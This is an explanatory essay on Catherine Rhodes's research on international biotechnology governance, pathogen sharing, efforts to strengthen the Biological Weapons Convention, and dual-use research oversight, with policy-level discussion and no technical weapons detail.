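# Catherine Rhodes on science governance, biological weapons control and AI risk

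## Catherine Rhodes's career and study of international biotechnology rules

Catherine Rhodes is a scholar of international relations who studies how treaties and international organisations govern the life sciences. From 2019 to 2021 she was Executive Director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity as a whole, including those from advanced artificial intelligence. Her own work is mostly about biology. She has said little directly about AI, some of it with co-authors, so any account of what her work implies for AI has to start with her research on pathogens, seeds, patents and weapons treaties.

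Dual-use research is research done for beneficial ends whose results could also be used to cause harm. A global catastrophic risk, in the definition Rhodes later adopted with her co-author Luke Kemp, is one that plausibly leads to the loss of 10% or more of the world's population. An existential risk is one with a plausible path to human extinction or to a drastic and permanent curtailment of societal progress.

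According to CSER, Rhodes's PhD was part of a project at the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling and acquisition of biological and toxin weapons. From 2008 to 2015 she worked at the University of Manchester's Institute for Science, Ethics and Innovation, where she studied what scientific responsibility means at the global level, how international organisations get scientific advice, and how states govern genetic resources. She was an Academic Project Manager at CSER for the three years before her directorship and is now an affiliate there.

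CSER doesn't say why it put a specialist in biotechnology rules in charge, but its description of her research suggests a reason. She works on how risks from technology combine with risks from governance, or from the lack of it. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Governing Biotechnology, From Avian Flu to Genetically-Modified Babies with Catherine Rhodes* (2018), Rhodes said that risk never comes from the technology alone, because people decide how to develop and use it, and that some of the danger comes from failing to govern it properly. Asked how much comes from each side, she said she had no answer. If she is right, rules that fit together badly are part of the hazard, which may be why CSER chose someone who has spent years cataloguing such rules to run a centre on catastrophe.

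### Four jobs for regulation

While a research assistant at Bradford, Rhodes argued in *Four Key Roles for Regulation of Biotechnology* (2007) that biotechnology needs regulation because it would do both good and harm, and some people might misuse it deliberately. She argued that some of this regulation has to be international, because the effects are global and states have to act together in several areas. The effects also fall unevenly, and the benefits may never reach the people who need them most. She therefore proposed four roles for regulation: promoting benefits; identifying, assessing and managing risks; preventing or minimising negative impacts; and building capacity, which means giving countries the institutions, knowledge and money to carry out the other three.

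Three years later, in *International Governance of Biotechnology*, Rhodes (2010) applied the roles to a single genetically modified food. Regulators would encourage its extra nutritional value. They would assess the health risks and perhaps manage them with a recommended daily intake. They would ban inserted genes from sources known to cause allergies, and they would help countries that cannot yet assess the risks learn to do so. Rhodes included this capacity-building more because of inequality than danger. She expected the benefits to concentrate in rich countries, which are also better placed to cope with the harms.

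She also answered a common objection to regulating new technologies, that nobody can regulate effects that nobody can foresee. In her view, governments have to decide which outcomes are unacceptable rather than predict which will occur. If states agree that no one should produce a genetically enhanced warfare agent, they can take measures against it without evidence that anyone is going to make one. This seems right for outcomes that somebody can name in advance, but it helps less with those nobody has thought of.

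### Thirty-seven rules and sixteen tests

The 2007 paper ended with the criticism that the existing international rules do not form a coherent set. The 2010 book, which is open access, makes that criticism at greater length. Rhodes counted as "international regulation" any written rules that states make for themselves and that every state may take up, from binding treaties to voluntary guidelines and codes. She excluded regional and bilateral agreements. She identified seven areas in which biotechnology has large effects and states need to act together, and found thirty-seven regulations relevant to them.

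| Issue area | Regulations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | 4 | BWC, Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Health and disease control | 13 | International Health Regulations, guidelines on the safety of modified foods |
| Environmental protection | 2 | Convention on Biological Diversity, Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety |
| Trade | 9 | World Trade Organization agreements, patent treaties, a treaty on plant genetic resources |
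| Drugs control | 5 | UN drugs conventions, World Anti-Doping Code |
| Social and ethical impacts | 4 | Declarations on the human genome and on cloning |
| Development | 0 | Only clauses inside the other areas' rules |

States adopted these texts, or their latest editions, between 1925 and 2009, and fifteen international organisations are involved in them. To test whether the texts form a coherent set, Rhodes drew up sixteen signs of coherence from established families of treaties, using the Geneva Conventions and their protocols as her worked example. Some signs concern content, such as a common purpose, common principles, shared definitions, and provisions that complement each other. Others concern form and administration: the same structure, review and dispute procedures, and legal force, and one organisation in charge. She also looked for a common history, cross-references between the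 texts, outsiders who treat the rules as one body, and gaps in coverage. A coherent set should show most of the sixteen signs, though not necessarily all.

By Rhodes's count, the biotechnology rules failed twelve of the tests and were ambiguous on four. Her summary table has thirteen noes, some of them qualified, and "clear issue focus" probably accounts for the difference. The closest the rules came to a common feature was a promise of technical or financial help, mainly for developing countries, which appears in some form in seventeen of the thirty-seven.

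The score is less damning than it looks. Rhodes grouped the thirty-seven regulations herself, whereas the Geneva Conventions were designed to belong together. A few of the regulations are older than genetic engineering, and such a collection could hardly have a common history or a single organisation in charge. Rhodes partly concedes this when she says that her selection method makes it hard to judge whether the set is self-contained. The score mostly shows that nobody designed these rules to work together. This matters only if particular rules place conflicting demands on a government, and Rhodes has real examples of such conflicts.

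### One shipment, two treaties

The best of them concerns imports of living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seed. Article 10.6 of the Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000, says that a lack of scientific certainty shall not prevent an importing country from acting to avoid or minimise possible harm. A government may therefore refuse a shipment because the plants might harm local biodiversity, even if the evidence is weak. This is a form of the precautionary principle, which permits action against a serious threat before there is proof of it.

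The exporting country might then complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement, which covers measures to protect human, animal and plant health, forbids a country to maintain such a measure without sufficient scientific evidence. Under Article 5.7, a country may act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, so long as it seeks more information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. But Rhodes found great uncertainty about the standards for using that clause and about whether it covers modified organisms at all. The agreement also lists the bodies whose standards count as a basis for national measures, and the Cartagena Protocol is not on the list. If protecting biodiversity is not the same as protecting plant health, the refusal may instead fall under the WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade Agreement, which Rhodes reads as requiring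 evidence of harm.

In a dispute known as EC-Hormones, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to say what status the precautionary principle has in international law. It accepted that a panel weighing the evidence could bear in mind that governments act prudently where human health faces irreversible damage, but held that the principle does not by itself free a panel from reading the agreement in the normal way. Rhodes points out that this concession seems to cover only threats to human health, and the worry about the seed is environmental.

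So a government could comply fully with one treaty and still lose a case under another. A careful government might call its refusal provisional and commission studies, which could satisfy both treaties, but it couldn't be sure of that.

A second conflict is between patent rights and the interests of farmers. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property rewards whoever took the inventive step. Under the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources, states recognise the contribution of the farmers and indigenous communities who developed the crops over generations. Anyone who takes seed from the treaty's shared pool may not claim rights that would limit others' access to it in the form received. This kind of conflict had already arisen in disputes over patents on basmati rice and neem products.

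Other problems come from gaps in the rules. A state that wants to export a genetically engineered bacterium may not know which of the rules on trade, disease, weapons, transport and biodiversity apply, and Rhodes found no cross-references between the trade and environmental texts to help it decide. The most prominent gap is in human genetics, where states had agreed only on declarations of principle. When Britain's fertility regulator refused one couple permission to select an embryo as a genetic match for a sibling, they went to the United States for the procedure.

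Rhodes judged that incoherence causes difficulty for thirteen of the fifteen functions she expects international regulation to perform, such as making states' behaviour predictable or settling conflicts. One exception is "realising values", because a state with several forums to choose from has more chances to promote what it cares about. This mainly benefits powerful states, which can move a dispute to whichever forum suits them. Several of her examples are potential disputes, so the book explains how the rules could fail better than it shows how often they do.

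Rhodes's remedies are modest. She proposes an international framework of principles, which need not be binding, drawn from those that states have already accepted. States would decide which principles take priority and then amend or supplement the rules to match. Rhodes admits that the agreed principles also conflict, which is a serious difficulty because states have avoided ranking precaution against free trade. She rejects scrapping the rules and starting again, since many of them serve other useful purposes and removing them would leave years without control. A single biotechnology treaty would have too much to cover and take too long to negotiate. Amending the texts one by one is possible but slow, and new agreements to fill the gaps could create more overlaps. Until the rules are reformed, she looks to cooperation between the organisations. For example, the World Intellectual Property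 Organization had supplied the World Health Organization (WHO) with information on avian influenza patents. Such cooperation depends on governments, however, and at a 2008 food summit they would not back joint work on biofuels even though food prices were rising.

Three years later, Rhodes (2013) moved from written rules to norms in *Lessons from the International Governance of Biotechnology*. The chapter uses case studies to trace how norms develop and operate in the international system, and draws lessons for people who analyse other areas of governance. It is an early sign that she thought the biotechnology case was useful for understanding other fields, though it doesn't revise the book's findings.

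### Who owns a virus?

The dispute over seeds and patents is part of a larger one about genetic resources, meaning genetic material of actual or potential value. This larger dispute became Rhodes's main subject at Manchester. In a 1983 resolution, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization called plant genetic resources a heritage of mankind, free for all to use. The Convention on Biological Diversity reversed that in 1992 by giving each state sovereign rights over the genetic resources on its territory. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 supplements the Convention with rules on access and benefit-sharing. A user needs the country of origin's prior consent and has to agree terms with it, including what the country gets in return.

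The fairness argument for this is strong. *Sharing Pathogen Sequence Data for Global Scientific Research* presents the Convention as a deliberate attempt to secure sovereign ownership and a fair share of commercial returns, and the Protocol as the enforcement it had lacked. Under the old common heritage principle, companies in rich countries could build profitable products from other people's plants and knowledge and owe nothing for them.

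In her second book, *Governance of Genetic Resources* (2013), Rhodes describes the field's resources, actors and rules, then considers what better governance would aim for. Neither this book nor her 2010 one seems to have been independently reviewed. The publisher's page for the 2013 book carries two endorsements. Amandine Orsini of Université Saint-Louis in Brussels recommends it to both newcomers and specialists, but notes that earlier studies had already covered this group of institutions. Charles Lawson of Griffith Law School in Australia welcomes its challenge to "some of the existing orthodoxy". The publisher chose these endorsements, so they are a poor source of objections, but the audience at one of her lectures did raise some.

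Rhodes gave the lecture in June 2012 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, on what happens when a state applies sovereign rights to a virus. GCRI's *Catherine Rhodes Gives Online Lecture on Pathogenic Genetic Resources and Sovereign Rights* describes a dispute over influenza samples. For years countries had sent samples to international centres under a non-binding WHO arrangement, so that scientists could analyse new strains and start on vaccines. In 2006 and 2007, as H5N1 bird flu spread, Indonesia withdrew from the arrangement and claimed the virus as its own under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Indonesia complained that foreign companies patented the resulting vaccines and sold them at prices poorer countries could not afford, and it had nothing but the virus to bargain with.

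Rhodes thought the legal claim dubious, because the Convention may not apply to pathogens at all and withholding samples may breach the International Health Regulations. Her main objection was the delay. If a country hands over samples only after it has agreed what it will get in return, every outbreak begins with a negotiation, and people can die while it goes on. The country also has the most leverage when the virus is most dangerous, which is when delay does the most harm. She therefore proposed separating access from benefit-sharing. Every country should have access to pathogens under a modified form of common heritage, regardless of any agreement on benefits, and sharing vaccines fairly should be a separate obligation.

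Some of her listeners thought Indonesia had acted sensibly, because a poor country gains by withholding samples if that forces a redistribution of vaccines. The reply was that slower vaccine development would hurt Indonesia too in the long run. Another participant raised the problem of free riders, countries that would take a share of the vaccines and contribute nothing. Rhodes answered that global health should come first regardless. A third wanted specific incentives for those who contribute samples, not principles.

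I think these objections apply to the weakest part of the proposal. Separating access from benefits removes the delay, but it also takes away the only leverage Indonesia had, and an appeal to common heritage does not make anyone deliver vaccines.

In 2011, WHO's members responded to the breakdown with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries pool samples of pandemic influenza viruses and get benefits in return. The framework replaced improvised bargaining with a standing multilateral arrangement, but it kept the exchange of samples for benefits, and countries can still deal bilaterally. Rhodes criticized this approach in 2012, arguing that sovereign rights are the wrong basis for governing things that mutate fast and cross borders easily. She predicted that in future outbreaks rich states would again secure vaccines for their own populations first. Rich countries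 did buy much of the early supply of Covid-19 vaccine, but the framework covers only influenza, so Covid-19 did not test it.

By the time of Rhodes's 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, the debate had moved from physical samples to genetic sequence data. A laboratory that has a virus's sequence can often do without the virus, but most regulation still deals with physical material. Rhodes said that before regulating sequence data, governments need to understand how it flows between scientists and whether some of it has to stay open. She did not rule out regulation, but said "we should be very wary of new rules that might enclose it". Toomey (2019) went further in *No One Is Sovereign Over Genetic Sequences*, arguing that extending the Nagoya Protocol to sequence information makes no sense, however appealing the redistribution, and will put lives at risk in times of disease.

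Governments have still not settled the rules on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). According to WHO, states adopted its Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty text, on 20 May 2025, but they left the annex on PABS for later. Writing for the Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that talks in September 2026 had brought positions closer without producing consensus. Negotiators were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen, which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, and whether to exclude influenza viruses from the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. In November, member states reaffirmed their aim of finishing in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement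 PABS Annex* (2026).

The planned system would cover both pathogens and their sequence data, and would link rapid sharing of them to rapid and equitable access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Rhodes wanted to remove this link between sharing and access. How much the system restricts access to the data will depend largely on the terms negotiators set for the databases.

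## Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention

Rhodes has worked on the Biological Weapons Convention since her PhD. The convention deals with people who want biological weapons, while the rules on sharing pathogens are written for recipients who want to make vaccines or tests.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a short treaty of fifteen articles, in force since 26 March 1975, according to UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Its first article does not list the use of biological weapons among the acts it bans, but Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, point out that the treaty covers use by referring to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol bans the use of biological and chemical weapons in war and applies to every state as customary law.

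Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers any microbe or toxin, however made, in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The treaty has no list of forbidden germs. It uses a general purpose criterion, a rule that bans a technology by the purpose it serves, so it also covers advances not yet made. In August 2026 the chair of talks on strengthening the treaty pointed to reports of AI designing viruses unknown in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie. The treaty already bans turning such a virus into a weapon, with no amendment needed.

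The general purpose criterion makes the convention harder to enforce. A vaccine maker may grow anthrax bacteria to test its product, but growing the same culture for a bomb is illegal. The tanks look alike in both cases, so enforcement depends on finding out what people intend.

Members also promise not to pass weapons on, to enforce the ban at home, to consult each other about suspected violations and to help a member that is attacked. Article X gives them a right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and much of the recent negotiation has been about that right.

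About every five years, members hold a review conference to assess the treaty and decide on further work. Article XII requires these reviews to take new science into account. Since 2003, diplomats and experts have also met between conferences, mostly to exchange information and views, leaving larger decisions to the next conference. States decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

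### Three staff and no inspectors

Rhodes and Kemp argue that the BWC's ban is broad but has very little institutional support. They compare the BWC with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same kind of criterion to chemistry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical treaty, had around 500 staff and an annual budget of around €70 million, while the BWC had a support unit of three people.

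| | Chemical Weapons Convention, 2019 | BWC, 2019 | BWC under the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | About 500 | 3 | 7 |
| Verification | Inspections | None | A working group to develop measures |
| Science advice | Scientific advisory board | No standing body | An open review group and a committee of 25 |

The 2019 figures come from the original version of Rhodes and Kemp's report, which they republished as a book chapter in 2024. By then the support unit had a fourth post, which the 2022 review conference approved only until 2027. The last column comes from the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), a chair's text that states have since revised but not adopted.

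The comparison of five hundred to three overstates what the BWC is missing. Many OPCW inspectors spent years watching governments destroy declared chemical stockpiles, and that destruction is now complete, as Dando and Whitby (2025) note in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*. No BWC member admits to having a biological stockpile, so a biological counterpart to the OPCW could be much smaller. Inspectors also don't guarantee compliance. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, four years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the OPCW could at least investigate and publish a finding, whereas the BWC has no inspectors of its own.

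Guthrie takes a more favourable view of the treaty in CBW Events. He notes that people often call it weak, but gives it much of the credit for limiting the spread of biological weapons, which many commentators had feared. The treaty's effect is hard to establish, because many armies may have found the weapons too unreliable to be worth having, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme for years after joining. The ban has probably helped to make these weapons disreputable, but it provided no way to identify who was cheating.

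Rhodes and Kemp found a further weakness in science and technology review, the process by which a treaty's members learn of scientific advances and judge what they mean for the treaty. The general purpose criterion makes it illegal to misuse a new technique, but somebody still has to notice the technique and work out how governments should respond. The OPCW has a scientific board for this, whereas the BWC has relied heavily on academies and research institutes. Rhodes and Kemp consider these bodies' efforts important but think they can lack the legitimacy of a formal process.

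### Designing a science panel

Rhodes and Malcolm Dando (2007) addressed this problem in *Options for a Scientific Advisory Panel*, twelve years before the report with Kemp. Their chapter belongs to a book on the "web of prevention", the idea that several mutually reinforcing measures can prevent misuse of the life sciences. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, argued for an international panel at around the same time. According to Pincock's *Call for bioweapons panel*, the society pointed out that the life sciences had no equivalent to the arrangements for chemical weapons.

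The hardest part of the design is deciding who sits on the panel. Revill (2023), in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC*, sets out three models: limited participation, open-ended participation and a hybrid of the two. A small panel is cheap and can consist of real specialists, but a government with nobody on it can easily dismiss an unwelcome finding as reflecting other countries' politics. This is much harder to do if every state may send an expert, but the meetings then cost more, poorer countries may struggle to send anyone, and the panel can turn into another diplomatic conference. A hybrid keeps a small group for the analysis and an open one for legitimacy. It needs more meetings and staff, and gives governments an extra stage at which to weaken the findings.

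If the panel reports only to the review conference, a warning may arrive nearly five years late. Annual reports would reach governments sooner, but the annual meetings have had little power to act on them.

The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls for a mechanism that includes recognised experts, can draw on others as needed and acts as an independent subsidiary body of the treaty. That independence is hard to reconcile with selection by governments, which any treaty body is likely to involve. Politics will probably enter when states choose the members and topics, well before the scientists start writing.

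### The 2016 review conference

Rhodes made a more general case in "Make the Biological Weapons Convention Work", an article she wrote alone for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 2017. In the passage quoted in CSER's *Catherine Rhodes in the Bulletin* (2017), she argued that treaties at their best "are not static objects" but "dynamic processes". They involve people outside government as well as states, and they both keep up with changes in the area they govern and help shape it. She thought this especially important for a treaty on fast-moving science, citing Crispr gene editing, gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population) and cheap DNA sequencing and synthesis, all of them converging with advances in other fields.

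On this argument, a general purpose criterion isn't enough, because members' shared understanding of what Article I covers can go out of date even if its wording stays the same for fifty years and still covers everything. Only regular work between governments and scientists can renew that understanding. The review conference of November 2016 was supposed to arrange such work for the next five years.

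Rhodes wrote that the Eighth Review Conference had "failed", and the quotation marks are fair because states did agree on a final document. *The Eight Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that they adopted no meaningful programme of work for 2017 to 2021 and no structural reforms. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that states agreed in principle to keep holding annual meetings, but that Iran would not support another full round of work between conferences. At a CSER event, Rhodes and Dando led a discussion of why so little had happened and how the political climate would affect the next few years.

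Rhodes also warned that progress before 2021 might stall completely within months. But the Arms Control Association reported that states reached a last-minute agreement on a three-year programme at their December 2017 meeting, so the annual expert meetings continued. Many governments had expected that meeting to fail too. The agreement saved the process Rhodes cared about, but the treaty still had the same tiny staff and no way to verify compliance.

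### Binding rules and the doubts about verification

The dispute at the 2016 conference had begun years earlier. In 1994 states agreed to negotiate measures to strengthen the treaty, and from 1995 to 2001 they worked on a protocol that would have added legally binding verification. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks stopped. Afterwards, states could agree only on the annual meetings.

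Some governments have wanted to resume negotiations on a binding protocol ever since. Hart writes in *Biological arms control* that the most divisive issue in both 2016 and 2017 was whether the work between conferences should name a legally binding instrument as its goal. A state that wants one has some reason to resist smaller steps, because governments that dislike inspections can point to a science panel and a busier meeting calendar as progress and feel less pressure to accept anything more. But resisting smaller steps did not produce a protocol either. Rhodes's view of treaties as processes suggests taking the smaller steps in the meantime, although that is an inference from her article, not a position she states there.

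Others doubt that anyone can verify a ban on biological weapons. Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, told the 2011 review conference that "it is not possible, in our opinion, to create a verification regime", as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. A serious argument for this view is that a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, whereas a few vials of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, in equipment that breweries and drug companies also use. An inspector who found no violations at one laboratory could still know very little about the one next door.

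But the chemical treaty also bans chemicals according to their purpose and still has inspectors, so the general purpose criterion does not by itself rule out inspection. Verification can also be useful without catching every vial. It can make a large programme, which needs buildings, staff and years of testing, harder to carry out, and it can give an innocent state a way to answer an accusation. Dando and Whitby conclude that the biological treaty's persistent weakness has wasted two decades. They seem right about the lost time, but that doesn't prove the 2001 draft would have worked.

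### The draft of 2025 and 2026

The 2022 review conference reopened both subjects. It set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, including through verification, and decided in principle to develop a mechanism for scientific review and advice and another for cooperation under Article X. One delegate told the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* that the decisions were meant to "bring the convention into the 21st century".

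The working group's draft of October 2025 contains a fairly complete design for a mechanism that would give scientific advice but could not decide policy. Every member state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of the topics states had assigned. A Reporting Committee of 25 would then study the same topics over two three-day meetings and produce findings and recommendations. Its members would serve as individuals, although governments would nominate them and the review conference would appoint them. Temporary groups of up to 15 people, some from outside the mechanism, could take on narrow technical questions.

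The mechanism is a hybrid in Revill's terms. Its committee of 25 comes closest to the scientific advisory panel in the title of Rhodes and Dando's chapter, but the Review Group makes the mechanism broader and more diplomatic than a panel. In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp noted the lack of a formal process, which the mechanism would provide.

The mechanism would also be easy to obstruct. Both bodies would adopt their reports by consensus, but the reports would have to include minority views, so a lone dissenter might not be able to suppress a finding. Obstruction is a bigger risk when subjects are chosen. The review conference would set the broad themes by consensus, and a temporary group could start work only if no state objected in writing by a deadline, so any government could block a study it feared. The mechanism's mandate would lapse unless the next review conference renewed it.

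Staffing is another weak point. In one place, the BWC Working Group's draft adds three posts to the support unit, for a total of seven, to cover all its new duties. In another, it approves three posts dedicated to science advice. If these are the same three posts, there would be no new staff to run the cooperation mechanism.

The draft is much less ambitious on verification. It would create a second working group, open to all members, to develop measures that could provide "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance". The group would consider inspections, mandatory declarations, investigations of alleged violations and possibly a permanent organisation, and would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. States would be agreeing to negotiate about verification, as they did in 1994.

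Delegates could not reach agreement in 2025, and the December session closed without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The chair scheduled an extra session for February 2026, which made modest progress. The August session made more, and by its end delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, including the composition of the Reporting Committee and almost all of the list of verification topics. They also settled a dispute between states that wanted yearly scientific reports and states that wanted reports to go only to the review conference. Under the compromise, the Review Group reports every year and the review conference receives a five-year compilation. This seems to strengthen the open group at the expense of the small committee, which in the 2025 draft had its own annual report to the states.

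The 93.5% is provisional, because states accept each paragraph only on condition that they later accept the whole document. Progress on science advice therefore depends on settling unrelated disputes. The hardest to resolve is over trade. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to export biological equipment and materials, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what might contribute to a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also singles out these transfer controls as deeply contested. Delegates have reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on science advice and on cooperation mirror each other. Rhodes objected to the same kind of bargain over influenza samples, where a measure that protects everyone has to wait until states settle who gets what.

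Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. The United States was also sometimes isolated. In August it questioned the words "legally binding" in the verification text and was the only state not to join a consensus on wording for the geographical and gender balance of the experts. Other delegates worried that rules on conflicts of interest would be ineffective without a penalty for experts who broke them. Guthrie, who has sat on advisory committees himself, thinks the risk to an expert's reputation is a sufficient penalty.

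The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates in a video message that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Rhodes and Kemp had already identified two of those three gaps in their 2019 report. Delegates had five days to finish a text for the 2027 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

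Guthrie says individual delegates were already wondering whether to move the work to another forum if that happened, and he thinks the Geneva Protocol would be the obvious choice. It has no equivalent of Article X, so states could set up science advice without also having to create a cooperation mechanism. But the Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, and a science panel is most useful earlier, while someone is still developing a weapon.

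## Dual-use research and scanning for emerging issues in bioengineering

The Biological Weapons Convention bans work on weapons, but research that could help someone build one is often ordinary public-health science. The best-known dispute about such dual-use research began in 2011, over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. The scientists wanted to understand how the virus might start a human pandemic. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that journals not publish the papers in full.

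In her 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Rhodes said that security specialists had been discussing for at least a decade whether some experiments were too risky to publish with complete methods, and that they had expected a case like this. They hadn't explained this very well to scientists. The researchers had permission to do the work, did it, and then found that they might not be able to publish it. The phrase "gain of function", which came mainly from the security and policy side, made the conversation harder. Biologists add functions to organisms all the time without creating any danger, and many felt that the label put harmless research under suspicion.

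The board changed its advice in 2012, after the scientists had revised their papers, and both papers came out that year. Some people had argued all along that open publication was safer, because everyone would then know about the risk. Rhodes's main point was that journals are a bad place to debate that question, and she didn't settle it herself.

### Moving review to the start

Rhodes argued that by the time a journal has a manuscript, "it's probably already too late to really contain the risk". Scientists may already have released the information by sending the text through an online system. Scientific careers also depend heavily on publishing, and a ban at that stage takes away the reward for work that somebody approved. She therefore wanted the risks discussed while scientists are designing a project and applying for funding. In Britain, the Wellcome Trust and two of the public research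 councils already ask applicants and reviewers to consider whether anyone could misuse the results.

Early review suits the bird flu case well, since the researchers set out to produce the property that alarmed the board. It helps less when a dangerous result is a surprise. Funders could ask scientists to report back if a project takes an unexpected turn, but journals would still face some of the hard cases.

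Applicants also can't usefully answer a question on a grant form if they don't know what a security risk looks like. Rhodes said that scientists need policymakers to tell them clearly which threats to take seriously, including, for example, whether any terrorist group is pursuing a particular capability and why that would matter. She saw little reason to expect scientists to know this if governments don't tell them. That is fair to scientists, but it puts governments in an awkward position because they often learn about such threats from secret intelligence and may worry that a public list of feared experiments would give people ideas for misuse.

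Rhodes divides the responsibility among scientists, policymakers and the public. She includes the public because the bird flu research might have helped prevent a pandemic or helped cause one, and she thinks society should decide how much risk to accept for that kind of benefit. She also didn't want everyone else to be able to blame the scientists if things went wrong.

When responsibility is shared, each party can easily leave it to the others. Rhodes set out each side's duties more specifically in "The future governance of biotechnology", her single-author chapter in *Preventing Biological Threats* (2015), a free guide to biological security edited by Whitby, Novossiolova and colleagues. She describes the duties as reciprocal. Society, through its governments, must make rules that let science help with social problems, and scientists must give governments the evidence and advice to choose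 those rules well.

### What scientists need to learn

Most of the chapter explains to scientists how decisions made in Geneva or Paris change their work in the laboratory. One of its examples is a laboratory safety standard. A specialist commission at the World Organisation for Animal Health drafts new guidance, an expert group helps revise it, and the member states adopt it. National veterinary authorities then issue their own instructions, laboratory managers write procedures and train people, and individual staff change how they work. Scientists can influence this process by sitting on expert groups, answering consultations or advising their own governments. Rhodes also suggests working through academies and professional societies, and in the interview she said it would be a lot to ask every scientist to take up policy as an extra job.

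Rhodes therefore uses "education" to mean more than a lecture on bioterrorism. The chapter quotes the ethicist Frida Kuhlau and colleagues, who argue that raising awareness doesn't by itself create a culture of responsibility, because scientists must also be able to apply what they know in difficult situations. CSER lists projects on biosecurity and ethics education among Rhodes's contributions.

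The obstacles to teaching scientists about misuse are mundane: science degrees have little spare time, teachers need materials, and a course for undergraduates doesn't reach people in mid-career. Rhodes also pointed out that biologists already have to think about patients' consent, the treatment of animals and the environment, so they can overlook misuse. She thought many of them know little about past biological weapons programmes and don't realise that scientists have always worked in them. All this is plausible, but the chapter contains no evidence that such teaching changes what scientists do.

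### The gene-edited babies

The interview came out days after the news that He Jiankui, a researcher in China, claimed to have edited the genomes of twin girls with CRISPR. Rhodes said she did not know the full details, but she found it worrying that several layers of oversight seemed to have failed at once. The funder, the university, the government or his colleagues should have been able to notice and intervene, and apparently none of them did.

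These layers are less independent than they look, because funders, universities and regulators mostly learn what a scientist is planning from that scientist. One person's secrecy can therefore defeat all of them. The early review that Rhodes recommends has the same weakness. It would have worked on the bird flu researchers, who were open about their plans, but would probably have missed He Jiankui.

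Rhodes was somewhat encouraged when scientists who worked on gene editing jointly called the experiment irresponsible and unethical. She said that in their position, such a reaction would put her off trying anything similar. That may well be true of most scientists, who depend on their colleagues' good opinion. But He Jiankui had acted against existing international ethics standards, and the condemnation came after the girls were born. Rhodes expected that regulation would also be needed, though she didn't know whether China would tighten its rules. She was cautious about international law because an earlier attempt to ban human cloning had produced only a UN declaration, after states disagreed about the status of the embryo.

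Rhodes regarded rogue scientists as an easier problem than well-intentioned scientists whose results help someone far away do harm. She conceded that separate advances can combine in ways nobody involved could predict. For example, a biological weapon needs a harmful organism and a means of spreading it, and two laboratories might each work on one of these for good reasons without knowing about each other.

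This is a serious difficulty for her argument, because a funder looks at one project at a time, and two applications, each harmless on its own, may reach different funders. Better education won't help much either if the missing information is in another field. Rhodes's partial answer was to hold meetings where scientists, policymakers and people who follow start-ups and investment look at where technology is going. She had already taken part in a related exercise that didn't include policymakers.

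### Two horizon scans

A horizon scan is a structured exercise in which experts propose, discuss and score emerging issues to find those that deserve early attention. Rhodes is third of 29 authors on *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), published in *eLife*. The names after the first five are almost entirely in alphabetical order, which suggests that she did more than most. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise. Rhodes was one of six experts who recruited its participants, and is 25th of 36 authors, again in nearly alphabetical order. Both lists of issues are collective work, so a particular item does not necessarily reflect her opinion.

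| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, all based in the UK or US | 38, from six continents |
| Issues proposed, shortlisted and chosen | 70, 34, 20 | 83, 41, 20 |
| Workshop in Cambridge | November 2016 | October 2019, with 25 present |
| Most relevant within 5 years | Human genome editing; military funding of bioengineering | Designing proteins by function; philanthropic funding of research |
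| In 5 to 10 years | Information security in automated laboratories; effects of the Nagoya Protocol | Gene drives in agriculture; engineered viruses that kill bacteria |
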